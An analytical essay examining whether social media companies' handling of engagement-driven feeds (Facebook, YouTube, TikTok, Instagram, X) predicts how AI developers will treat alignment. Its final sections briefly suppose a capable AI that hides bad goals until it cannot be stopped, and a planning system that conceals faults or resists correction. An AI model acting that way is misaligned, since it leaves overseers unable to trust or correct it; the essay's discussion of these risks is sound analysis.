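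Users who spend less time on a site are not necessarily worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe someone who dislikes toxic posts but cannot resist reading the comments when she sees one. More toxic posts would make her more engaged and less happy. In a separate experiment, they showed posts to 4,120 people and found that those who saw more toxic ones were 18% more likely to open the comments. They also found suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts. People did not seem to want more money to read posts that merely contained swearing.

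Whether a company profits from such posts may depend on how it earns its money. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if it keeps them there longer. If users paid a subscription instead, harmful content would reduce what they were willing to pay, and the incentive would disappear. This holds only without network effects, where people stay on a service because others are there, and most social media depends on such effects. The Netflix engineer had made a similar argument in reply to Vendrov and Nixon, that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it should be aligned with what people want as long as their spending reflects what they want.

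All of this assumes that hiding toxic posts is an improvement, and recent evidence makes that less certain. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points, and people felt lonelier. Hiding the same number of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause was probably the loss of the toxic posts in particular.

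The researchers think that toxic posts often come from friends or from people on the user's own political side, and that hiding them cuts the user off from what those people are talking about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds held more posts from peers. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being when they moved toxic posts down the feed without hiding them, so the effect may depend heavily on the method. A company that had strictly filtered its feed in 2022 to help its users might have lost money and made some of them more anxious. These findings seem to support Vendrov's insistence on a well-validated measure.

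### Why short tests favour engagement

A company trying only to make money could also neglect alignment by mistake. Platforms decide on most changes to their feeds with A/B tests, in which they give the new version to some randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest, who keep the old one. These tests typically run for one or two weeks and measure things like clicks and the number of posts viewed, according to Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper records a day of discussion among academic researchers and staff from seven platforms.

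Suppose a team removes clickbait from a feed. In the first week, people click less because there is less to tempt them. The benefit comes later, when users who would have grown tired of clickbait keep coming back, which platforms call retention. A two-week test records the full drop in clicks but almost none of the gain in retention, so the team abandons the change. Another team makes headlines more enticing, sees clicks rise and keeps its change. After several years of such decisions, the feed will favour whatever raises clicks within two weeks, even if every manager wants users to be content in the long run.

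Demoting low-quality content can reduce engagement at first but increase it later, so a two-week test would have led both Facebook and YouTube to the wrong decision. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed that did less to demote low-quality posts, chiefly clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. Within three months, it had recovered and passed that of users whose recommendations had not changed.

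However, long tests do not always favour alignment. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a feed that was closer to chronological. Their time on the site was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The practitioners concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back better than a chronological feed does. They also thought that companies could improve retention further by adding signals of quality and by asking users about particular posts. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether asking users has this effect. The people who hold the private evidence work for the platforms, or used to, and have some reason to believe that good feeds are profitable.

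Long-run measures are useful, but longer tests are hard to run because a feed's formula has many weights, and testing even a small fraction of the possible combinations for months would require an enormous number of users. Companies can instead try to infer the best weights from past behaviour, but they may mistake correlation for causation. For example, people who write long comments may return more often because they were already keen, rather than because the feed showed them posts worth commenting on. General questions about satisfaction help little, because even large changes to a feed hardly change people's answers.

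Asking about individual posts works better, and five of the seven platforms already did so. Very few users answer, so a company has to train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Small changes in wording also alter the results. For instance, many people will agree that a post was worth their time, so that question does little to separate good posts from mediocre ones. The practitioners hoped generative AI would make it cheaper to judge the quality of posts, although in early 2024 they regarded this as speculation.

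These difficulties make the record look less like indifference, but they don't fully excuse it, because the companies chose to rely on short tests and could have checked them. Facebook and YouTube both set aside groups of users for long comparisons, and companies often set goals for their teams over six to twelve months. Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz have criticised the habit, arguing that recommender systems concentrate on short-sighted improvements for individual users, which significantly harms users' long-term interests.

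### How the prediction has fared

Vendrov was right that companies will accept a short-term loss for a measure they trust. YouTube gave up 0.5% of its watch time for a while, and Facebook used quality terms that at first reduced the number of posts people viewed. More recently, Pinterest began ranking some recommendations by whether users were likely to return to what they had saved, not just by immediate clicks. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a test of this method on 24 million users, after which Pinterest adopted it for one part of its service.

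In each case, though, the company wanted people to use its platform more in the long run. *Save, Revisit, Retain* explains that sustained engagement usually brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. This is a kind of voluntary alignment, and users probably gain from it. But retention measures whether people come back, and people come back to things they regret. Vendrov expected companies to optimise for value to users, but in these examples they optimised for their own longer-term interest.

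The harder test is a change that costs a company more and may never pay for itself. Facebook's losses in the two outside experiments were more than ten times the temporary losses that Facebook and YouTube are known to have accepted, though the measures differ. There is also no sign that Facebook would have regained the time. Stray and colleagues' experiment lasted six months, twice as long as YouTube needed to recover, although their figure averages the whole period and could hide a late recovery. Losing 7% of desktop time would be unwelcome to a company like Meta but hardly ruinous. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for Facebook from about 2024, when language models made such ranking practical, but only in that Meta could have afforded the change. The premise is weaker for earlier years, because the companies had only crude measures of what users valued.

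X is harder for Vendrov to explain, since the experiment suggests that it might have lost nothing by aligning its feed. When X rebuilt the feed around Grok in January 2026, it still ranked posts by predicted engagement. But Stray and colleagues did not publish their results until March, so X did not have this evidence when it designed the system. The researchers also never systematically checked the language-model scores behind Diverse Approval, so they did not provide the well-validated metric that Vendrov had asked for. Members of the team say that people often ask them whether any platform would adopt such an algorithm. They are building open-source feeds for users of Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, to make sure that one does.

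## What did the companies know, and what did they change unprompted?

Premise 3 is that companies knew about the faults in their feeds and mostly chose to leave them. To distinguish that choice from ignorance or inability, we need to know when staff found each fault, when they had a fix, and what their managers did next.

Nearly all the evidence comes from people arguing for one side. Whistleblowers copy the documents that alarm them, plaintiffs' lawyers quote the sentences that help them win, and companies publicise the changes that worked. A routine fix that nobody opposed is unlikely to appear in any of these sources.

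### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), announced that the News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other. He cited research finding that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but he thought that time would be more valuable to them and that the change would be good for the business in the long run.

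Internal documents show a further motive, which was that staff feared users might eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. Rachel Metz of CNN Business found that the company drew up its plan quickly that December. The two motives are compatible, and an employee gave both in a training video, citing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

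Facebook measured success with a system that gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment, and 30 for a substantial comment. It then multiplied these points by factors that depended on how well the people knew each other. Before multipliers, a post with 100 likes and one substantial comment earned 130 points, while one with 20 likes and ten substantial comments earned 320.

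People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had also slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day, so the company had given up some of its users' time for things it wanted more. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer many said their feeds had got worse.

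That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and put pressure on his staff to make bad ones. Peretti was not neutral, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic from the change, but Facebook's own data scientists reached much the same conclusion. They found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares, which is the kind of effect that experiments on individual users miss. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%, though party officials have an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks.

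Facebook replied that America's partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had an "integrity" team to limit the damage. James Barnes, who left in 2019, said that Facebook had hoped to bring people together but had become too complex for the company to foresee how the change might backfire. Ignorance is a fair explanation for launching the change in 2018, but not for keeping it in place from the spring of 2019 onwards.

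### The fixes that Facebook declined

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on a related part of the feed's formula, which promoted a post if people further down the chain were likely to comment on it or share it again. In tests, weakening this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

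Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to apply it more widely. According to her April 2020 memo, he was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced in 2018.

This is the strongest evidence that Facebook made a choice. Its staff had found a fault and had a remedy already working on some subjects, and its chief executive limited what he would give up to extend it. But the memo is one employee's record of one meeting, and the remedy may have helped less than its supporters hoped. Removing reshared posts altogether had no significant effect on affective polarization in the 2020 election experiments. That result makes Zuckerberg's refusal look less harmful, but it doesn't improve his reasons, because he could not have known it in April 2020.

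Facebook moved some way towards the proposal in August 2021, when it expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. By then, critics were blaming it for its part in the run-up to the attack on the US Capitol, and users were saying in surveys that they wanted less politics. Backstrom said that the drawbacks of relying on engagement for such subjects had come to outweigh the benefits.

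The policy lasted until January 2025, when Meta announced that it would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, and would again rank them partly by users' behaviour. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, stopped demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta said that its systems had made too many mistakes and suppressed legitimate speech. That may be a sincere view of what users and society need, but the reversal shows that a company can easily withdraw measures it adopted voluntarily.

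### Three years of the "angry" reaction

From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Staff soon suspected that this would reward controversial posts and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news (Merrill and Oremus, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, The Washington Post, 2021).

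The headline is a little unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook gave all the new reactions the same extra weight, not just anger. People clicked "love" about 26 times as often as "angry", so most of the extra points went to posts that people loved. But even a small share of reactions can do harm if it is concentrated on the worst posts.

In 2018, Facebook cut the value of every reaction to that of four likes. In 2019, staff proposed reducing "angry" to one like or to nothing, which one employee considered easy. Managers rejected the worldwide version at the last minute. A colleague later wrote that caution had won out "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Some staff had also pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The recorded reason for the refusal was therefore reluctance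 to judge between emotions, not lost revenue.

In 2020, further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes and then, in September, set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. The weight of "angry" was still zero in October 2021. No law required the change, but Facebook made it three years after the first warnings, and one internal document recorded no effect on how active users were.

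The same documents describe a clear case in which Facebook tried to suppress harmful posts but was unable to, and didn't notice. It halved the scores of posts that its software classified as harmful. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as many as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

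### What Frances Haugen alleged

Much of this became public because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation at Facebook, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and the Securities and Exchange Commission. She told a Senate subcommittee that the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but would not do so "because they have put their immense profits before people" (Haugen, 2021, *Statement of Frances Haugen*). She said Facebook consistently chose profit when it conflicted with safety. Zuckerberg replied that this was "just not true".

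The word "consistently" in her claim is stronger than her documents support. Merrill and Oremus found that executives sometimes heeded warnings about the ranking system and sometimes seemed to brush them aside. Nieman Lab (2021) also described the managers' response as mixed. Facebook weakened the reshare boost for politics and health, and it eventually stopped rewarding anger. Still, Stepanov's memo is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's flat denial.

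### A study that Meta stopped

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened to people who stopped using Facebook. After a week without it, people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others, according to internal documents quoted in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by lawyers for American school districts.

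The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work, dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, and later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact* reports that one researcher had written that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet about the results to the conduct of tobacco companies.

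Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were relying on "cherry-picked quotes". In a fuller version of his answer, reported by Legal Reader, Stone said people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after leaving it simply because they expect to. He said Meta had designed the study to overcome this problem, but the initial pilot failed to do so.

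The objection is serious, because people who give up Facebook know that they have done so. If the pilot could not separate the effects of Facebook from people's expectations, Meta could truthfully have told Congress that it had no way to measure the harm. But a failed pilot is normally a reason to design a better study. If the plaintiffs are right that Meta abandoned the question, its remaining ignorance was partly its own choice. The documents behind the filing were not public when the story was first reported, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said that Meta objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, not to unsealing itself. The study also tested Facebook as a whole, so it cannot show how much of any harm came from the ranking.

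### Tools that teenagers barely used

TikTok's records on a tool meant to limit teenagers' screen time are more damaging, if Kentucky quoted them fairly in its October 2024 lawsuit against the company. Faulty redactions in the complaint let reporters read the internal material (Louisville Public Media, 2024). In TikTok's own experiment, screen-time prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a fall of 1.4%.

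Kentucky alleges that TikTok judged the tool's success by three measures, none of which was a reduction in screen time. The first was whether press coverage of the tool made the public trust TikTok more. Boise State Public Radio (2024) quotes a document in which a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent". Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) reports that an executive approved the tool only on condition that it had a minimal effect on the company's "core metrics". ABC News' report under the same headline adds that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. On this account, TikTok did nothing when the tool barely reduced use.

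TikTok responded that the complaint quoted selectively from outdated documents, and it pointed to its other safeguards for young users. Context might change the meaning of the project manager's remark, but it seems less likely to explain the 10% threshold, which committed TikTok in advance to reconsidering the tool if it worked.

A similar dispute arose in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial over harm to children. Meta later settled the case. In 2021, Instagram had introduced Take a Break, a feature that suggested users stop scrolling after a set time, but only if they had turned it on. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Meta for eight years in all, testified that the feature was "designed to fail" (AFP, *Meta safety tools 'designed to fail', former employee tells landmark US trial*, 2026). He also compared optional safety settings to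 an airbag that the driver must switch on before every journey (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026).

According to an internal document shown in court, only 1.8% of teenagers at one point used Instagram's Take a Break reminders. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had written publicly that more than 90% of those who turned the reminders on kept them on, but Meta had never disclosed how few turned them on. Mosseri testified that the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished Instagram had fixed the problem sooner, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Instagram turned the reminders on by default for teenagers in late 2024, and the states' lawyer pointed out that the states had sued Meta the year before.

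Mosseri objected that lawyers and reporters were taking small pieces from much longer documents. In the Associated Press's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026), he appears frustrated that the states' lawyer kept returning to one feature when Instagram had launched many. He said such problems have no single solution. Meta's lawyer asked Béjar whether he had solved any of the risks he had worked on, and Béjar agreed that nobody had.

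These answers explain why Instagram could not end excessive use, but not why it took three years to change a default. Meta knew from its own test of hidden like counts how much defaults matter. Béjar still claimed more than he could show, because his phrase describes an intention. Instagram may have planned for Take a Break to fail, or it may have launched the feature, enjoyed the publicity and neglected it. Either would be evidence of low priority, but only planning for it to fail would be deceit.

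The trial also raised the possibility that executives had avoided learning about harms. Instagram staff preparing a presentation for Mosseri had discussed advice from Meta's lawyers to leave out some data to limit his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he was unaware of this and, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026), denied ever encouraging his staff to bring him less information. Both statements could be true if the lawyers were deciding what to leave out.

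### What YouTube changed

YouTube has the best record of changing its ranking without being forced to. In 2011 it noticed that people often clicked on a video and quickly left, because the title or thumbnail had misled them. The next year it added viewing time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%, according to Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube. The change was an improvement for viewers, but longer viewing also gives YouTube more chances to sell adverts, so the company had replaced one proxy objective with a more profitable one.

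Viewing time was also a flawed measure. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights and make-up tutorials, and saw that the company's data could not show this. In January 2017, YouTube began using a continuing survey, which reached nearly 10% of its users, to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched. Arab News reported that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximise viewing time. Goodrow later described a measure called "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that people rate four or five stars out of five.

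YouTube still uses the surveys. PPC Land's 2026 article *YouTube finds no link between upload breaks and view counts* lists survey results among the inputs to YouTube's recommendations. It is less clear how much the results count. The Mozilla Foundation has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers that describes a trade-off between engagement and satisfaction.

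High ratings did not guarantee social alignment. Goodrow acknowledged in 2017 that someone might sincerely rate a video claiming the moon landing was faked as one of the best of the week, and the system would then recommend it more widely. YouTube addressed this in January 2019, when it said it would stop recommending "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and others that could misinform people in harmful ways. It said the change would affect less than 1% of the site's content and that people could still find the videos by searching.

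Up to nine outside evaluators judged each sampled video, and YouTube trained software to imitate their judgements. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) reports that by the autumn, Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) notes that YouTube had put the fall at just over 50% in June. YouTube defined borderline content and measured the fall itself.

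Outside researchers found a real but less consistent effect. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that conspiracy videos YouTube had stopped recommending were shared less on Twitter and Reddit. But sharing of videos from conspiracy-minded channels rose overall, which suggests that some creators and viewers adapted. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) found that results varied by subject and over time. In one comparison, the share of recommended videos promoting conspiracy theories about the 9/11 attacks rose from 14% to 43%, then fell back. YouTube has kept the policy at least on paper, since a YouTube page on misinformation still described it in 2025.

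Goodrow's account also explains why YouTube could afford this restraint. Many advertisers refused to appear beside borderline videos, so YouTube lost a chance to earn money each time someone watched one, and surveys showed that most viewers did not want them. "Responsibility is good for business", he wrote. YouTube deserves credit for overruling the minority who enjoyed these videos, but the episode does not show what the company would do if responsibility reduced its profits.

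### Community Notes

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections or explanations, and the site attaches a note to a post only if people who have usually disagreed about other notes agree that it is helpful. Notes tend to reduce further sharing of a post, but many appear after most of the sharing has happened.

Twitter started Community Notes before Musk bought the company. He expanded it, and it has survived much of the company's retreat from other moderation. It also costs the company little, because volunteers do the work and the feed can keep ranking posts by engagement. Twitter had added the notes as a new safeguard, but Meta adopted a similar system in 2025 to replace its American fact-checkers.

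### What made the companies act?

Comparing what these decisions cost with the pressure the companies were under gives some idea of why they acted.

| Decision | Known effect on the business | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by viewing time, 2012 | Views fell by 20%, but longer viewing sells more adverts | Little apparent |
| YouTube adds satisfaction surveys, 2017 | No loss reported | Complaints from advertisers and regulators |
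| Facebook rewards interactions, 2018 | Less time spent, but better daily use | Anger in Washington over Russian interference |
| YouTube demotes borderline videos, 2019 | Probably little or no loss | A series of scandals |
| Facebook declines wider limits on reshares, 2020 | Would have risked fewer interactions | Warnings from staff |
| Facebook stops counting "angry", 2020 | No loss of activity | Research and pressure from staff |
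| Facebook limits the boost for live video, 2021 | Not published | The attack on the Capitol |
| Instagram turns on Take a Break by default, 2024 | Not published | The states' lawsuit |

The companies often came under pressure before they changed their feeds. The Star's *To answer critics, YouTube tries a new metric* (2019) links YouTube's search for a measure of "quality watch time" to its scandals. Facebook had weighted live videos up to 600 times as heavily as other posts, and cut the limit to 60 only after the attack on the Capitol. Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, predicted in 2017 that the company would not act until public outcry grew severe or its methods began to reduce viewing time. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe the whole industry as reactive, dealing with problems one at a time and often only once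 they are widespread.

But pressure was not enough by itself, and companies sometimes acted without much of it. Facebook was under constant criticism in the spring of 2020 and still refused the wider change to reshares. YouTube stopped optimizing for clicks in 2012 with no obvious scandal to answer. How much a company stood to lose from a change seems to explain more. No company in these cases is known to have accepted a lasting loss in the measure it cared about most, and the one refusal with a recorded commercial reason was made to avoid risking such a loss. Even when companies had little to lose, they did not always act promptly, as the three years Facebook took to address the "angry" reaction show.

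Premise 3 is therefore partly right. Facebook did not foresee what its 2018 change would do, and it could not always make its remedies work. But by 2020 it understood one of the faults well enough to fix it more widely, and chose not to if that would reduce interactions. TikTok seems to have made a similar choice about its time-limit tool. This evidence cannot establish whether companies "mostly" chose to leave known faults alone, because nobody outside them has a full list of the fixes their staff proposed and what became of each. Such a list might make the companies look better, since routine repairs rarely leak, or worse, since staff whose lawyers warn them about litigation may never write down their worst findings.

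## How much can conduct with feeds tell us about conduct with powerful AI?

Premise 4 is that the companies developing powerful AI act on the same motives that shaped social media feeds. Three of these companies have also run feeds. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, Google owns YouTube, and xAI owned X when *Foom* published its article. Zuckerberg, who decided in 2020 how much engagement Facebook would risk to limit reshares, still leads Meta. It is reasonable to start by expecting the same people to weigh revenue against users' interests in much the same way, though a company can behave differently in a new market.

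Chatbots, like feeds, have also been trained on a proxy objective. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay by Jessica Dai in The Gradient, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their early chatbots. A person, or for Anthropic's Claude another AI, picks the better of two answers. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers would be preferred, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. A system can score well on predicted preference, or on a feed's predicted engagement, and still serve people badly. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT who has worked on both kinds of system, calls present and future concerns variants of the same problem.

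In *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (Brookings, 2021), the economist Anton Korinek drew a similar lesson from Frances Haugen's documents. Facebook's ranking model was then the largest neural network in the world, with some 12 trillion parameters, and it predicted what people would engage with better than any team of human experts. Korinek asked how anyone could control far more capable future systems if they could not deal with this one.

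In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks everyone knows how to align feeds much better with their users and why companies don't, whereas aligning AI in general is vastly harder. He is too confident about feeds, because users' values are hard to measure. But if he is right, companies that neglected the easier task seem unlikely to take on the harder one.

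Companies spend enormous sums on very hard problems, including building the AI models themselves, when they expect a return. So we can't predict whether a company will align its AI just from how hard alignment is. We need to compare the cost of alignment with what the company would lose without it.

### Whose goals do feeds serve?

In an essay, Sam Altman gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Mowshowitz replied that the feeds are "clearly aligned to the companies in question". If so, they are evidence that the interests of companies and users conflict, and they give little reason to think that companies cannot control what they build.

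*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses two invented characters to distinguish software that fails to do what its operator wants from software that does what its operator wants at other people's expense. Ted builds software to screen job applicants and leaves out their race to avoid bias, but the software infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. Mark builds a feed to maximise engagement, learns that it has sharply increased political polarization, and changes nothing. Ted needs better engineering, but that would only help Mark do more of the same, so Korinek and Balwit think Mark's case calls for norms and laws.

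Mark's story is tidier than Facebook's, since the evidence that feeds sharply increase polarization is weak. But it shows why a company's treatment of its users is weak evidence of its ability to control a machine. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, objected to Altman's example for this reason. His main worry is that nobody will be able to align superintelligent AI with any goal, and he thought feeds were a misleading example of the problem. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied that anyone who can align AI with people's long-term goals can, by definition, align it with some goal. Ladish is right, so success at Altman's task would relieve Lifland's worry too. But the failure of feeds to serve users' long-term goals isn't evidence that companies can't align AI with any goal, because the feeds pursued engagement very effectively.

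But feeds have not always done what their owners wanted. In March 2021, Zuckerberg launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines, yet Facebook became a source of rampant misinformation about them. Korinek classes this as a failure of the company to control its own system, unlike most of the problems that Haugen exposed. Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking seems to be another such failure. Korinek and Balwit divide controlling an AI system into three steps: working out what the owner wants, conveying this to the system, and getting the system to act on it correctly. Facebook probably failed at the second step, because its formula treated comments as a sign of meaningful conversation.

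These failures are some evidence that a rich and well-staffed company can fail to make a fairly simple system do what it intends. They are not evidence that companies are unwilling to align their systems, because a company has every reason to correct a system that frustrates its own plans. The objection that feeds are aligned with their owners therefore works against anyone who uses feeds to predict that companies will lose control of powerful AI. It does not reassure users or the public, who would have good reason to fear a powerful AI system that served only its owner.

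### When failure hurts the company

A company that loses control of its AI may be among the first to suffer. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or leaks its secrets, the customer will leave. A commentator in one online discussion expected this to keep dangerous systems off the market. The commentator argued that opaque AI that is hard to steer is hard to sell, and that few companies would rely on a system with even a 1% chance of severe failure.

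Others in the discussion were not persuaded. One said that the market rewards AI that does not frighten customers and regulators, but that such AI may still be dangerous. Another argued that a capable system with bad goals might behave perfectly until it could no longer be stopped, just as people planning a coup hide their plans, so its owner could not infer its goals from its good service before then. Someone also pointed out that social media companies had deployed opaque and harmful ranking algorithms very successfully. The first commentator answered that companies accept opacity only where the benefits outweigh the costs. This is probably true, but the benefits of powerful AI to its owner could be very large, so companies might accept opacity there too.

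Companies have a strong self-interested motive to prevent failures that are frequent, visible and bad for their customers. The motive is much weaker when a failure is rare and most of the damage falls on others. For example, suppose a company worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of a disaster. The disaster would destroy the company and cost everyone else $10 trillion. On average, the safeguard would save everyone else $100 billion but save the company only $0.5 billion, half its price. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore not buy it.

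Executives of AI companies have more than money at stake, though. Some of them think AI might kill them or their families, while nobody at Facebook had reason to think that about the weight its feed gave to comments. This probably makes some difference to them, because fear of a catastrophe can motivate restraint where a slow and disputed effect on users' moods does not.

But fear can also make developers hurry. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and control of AI might pass to people less mindful of its effects on society. An early Facebook employee, writing in Fortune (2026), describes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as caught in the same trap, and says they are right to believe that a rival would take their place. An executive who sincerely fears what a careless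 rival might build can therefore conclude that it is responsible to build it first. Facebook could not reason this way about its feed, so the possibility of catastrophe makes AI developers harder to predict from the history of feeds, but does not make them reliably safer.

### Companies with no comparable feed

OpenAI and Anthropic had no part in the decisions that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter made about their feeds. It is fair to judge OpenAI and Anthropic by that record only if something the two groups of companies have in common caused the feeds to be misaligned.

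Dai expects the need for revenue to give makers of general-purpose AI an incentive to place as few constraints on their models as possible, much as it has led online platforms to default to the bare minimum of moderation. Dai accepts that most people at OpenAI are not there just to get rich, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its turn towards profit concerned them. But an organisation's objectives can differ from those of its staff, and both companies have products to sell and investors to satisfy.

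This argument describes the incentive convincingly, but it adds little to the comparison with social media as evidence about what OpenAI and Anthropic will do. It relies on how platforms behaved to predict how AI companies will behave, and premise 4 leaves open whether that prediction is sound. AI companies that rely more on subscriptions than advertising may also have less to gain from keeping dissatisfied users engaged.

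OpenAI has had a feed of its own, but too briefly to leave much of a record. When it launched the video app Sora in the autumn of 2025, Altman set out principles for what the app would show. The app was meant to learn users' true goals and help them get fit, start a business or stay closer to friends. It would also help users who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", because OpenAI did not want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent.

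This is a better aim than predicted engagement in one respect, because it refers to what people want over the long term, but it still leaves out everyone else. A person who sincerely wants to be angry may take that anger out on others, so a feed that followed the principle faithfully could have good user alignment and poor social alignment. Altman was also describing intentions at a launch, as Zuckerberg was in January 2018. Such intentions matter less than what a company does when acting on them starts to hurt its business.

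### Feeds do not make plans

Vendrov and Nixon hoped that work on feeds would directly help with advanced AI. Both kinds of system need to learn from human feedback, resist manipulation, and explain their choices. They guessed that fully aligning recommender systems might solve 1% to 10% of the problem of aligning AI as capable as people, though they could also imagine 0.1% or 90%.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that much would carry over. He argued that advanced AI is hard to align because it acts deliberately and makes plans in situations its designers had not seen before, whereas recommender systems do neither. Vendrov replied on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that this was the crux of their disagreement. He said that a small but growing share of recommender systems used reinforcement learning and could carry out complex new sequences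 of actions in pursuit of an objective. They also met new situations all the time, because they worked in a changing world. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this, since most reinforcement learning systems he was aware of seemed to repeat what had worked before. He thought the likely exceptions were a few very large projects that had mastered games, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero.

Shah had the stronger argument. Vendrov named no feed that had made such a plan, and X's published formula does not reward planning. AI agents that write software or run experiments do have to plan, so a method that aligns a feed may fail on an agent. Vendrov and Nixon themselves warned that success with feeds could give people false confidence in other AI if the methods stopped working as systems became more capable. A company with a good feed would therefore not have shown that it could control powerful AI.

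However, Shah's point is about what researchers can learn from feeds, while *Foom*'s argument is about what companies are willing to do. A difference in technology affects that willingness only if it changes what companies know or what they stand to lose, and an AI's ability to plan may change both. Facebook took three years to stop rewarding "angry" reactions, though nothing in the software prevented an earlier change. A system that can plan might conceal a fault or resist correction. Companies that put off repairs until the harm is plain, as social media companies often did, would then be taking a much greater risk. Korinek makes the related point that corrections after the fact cannot restore lives already lost.

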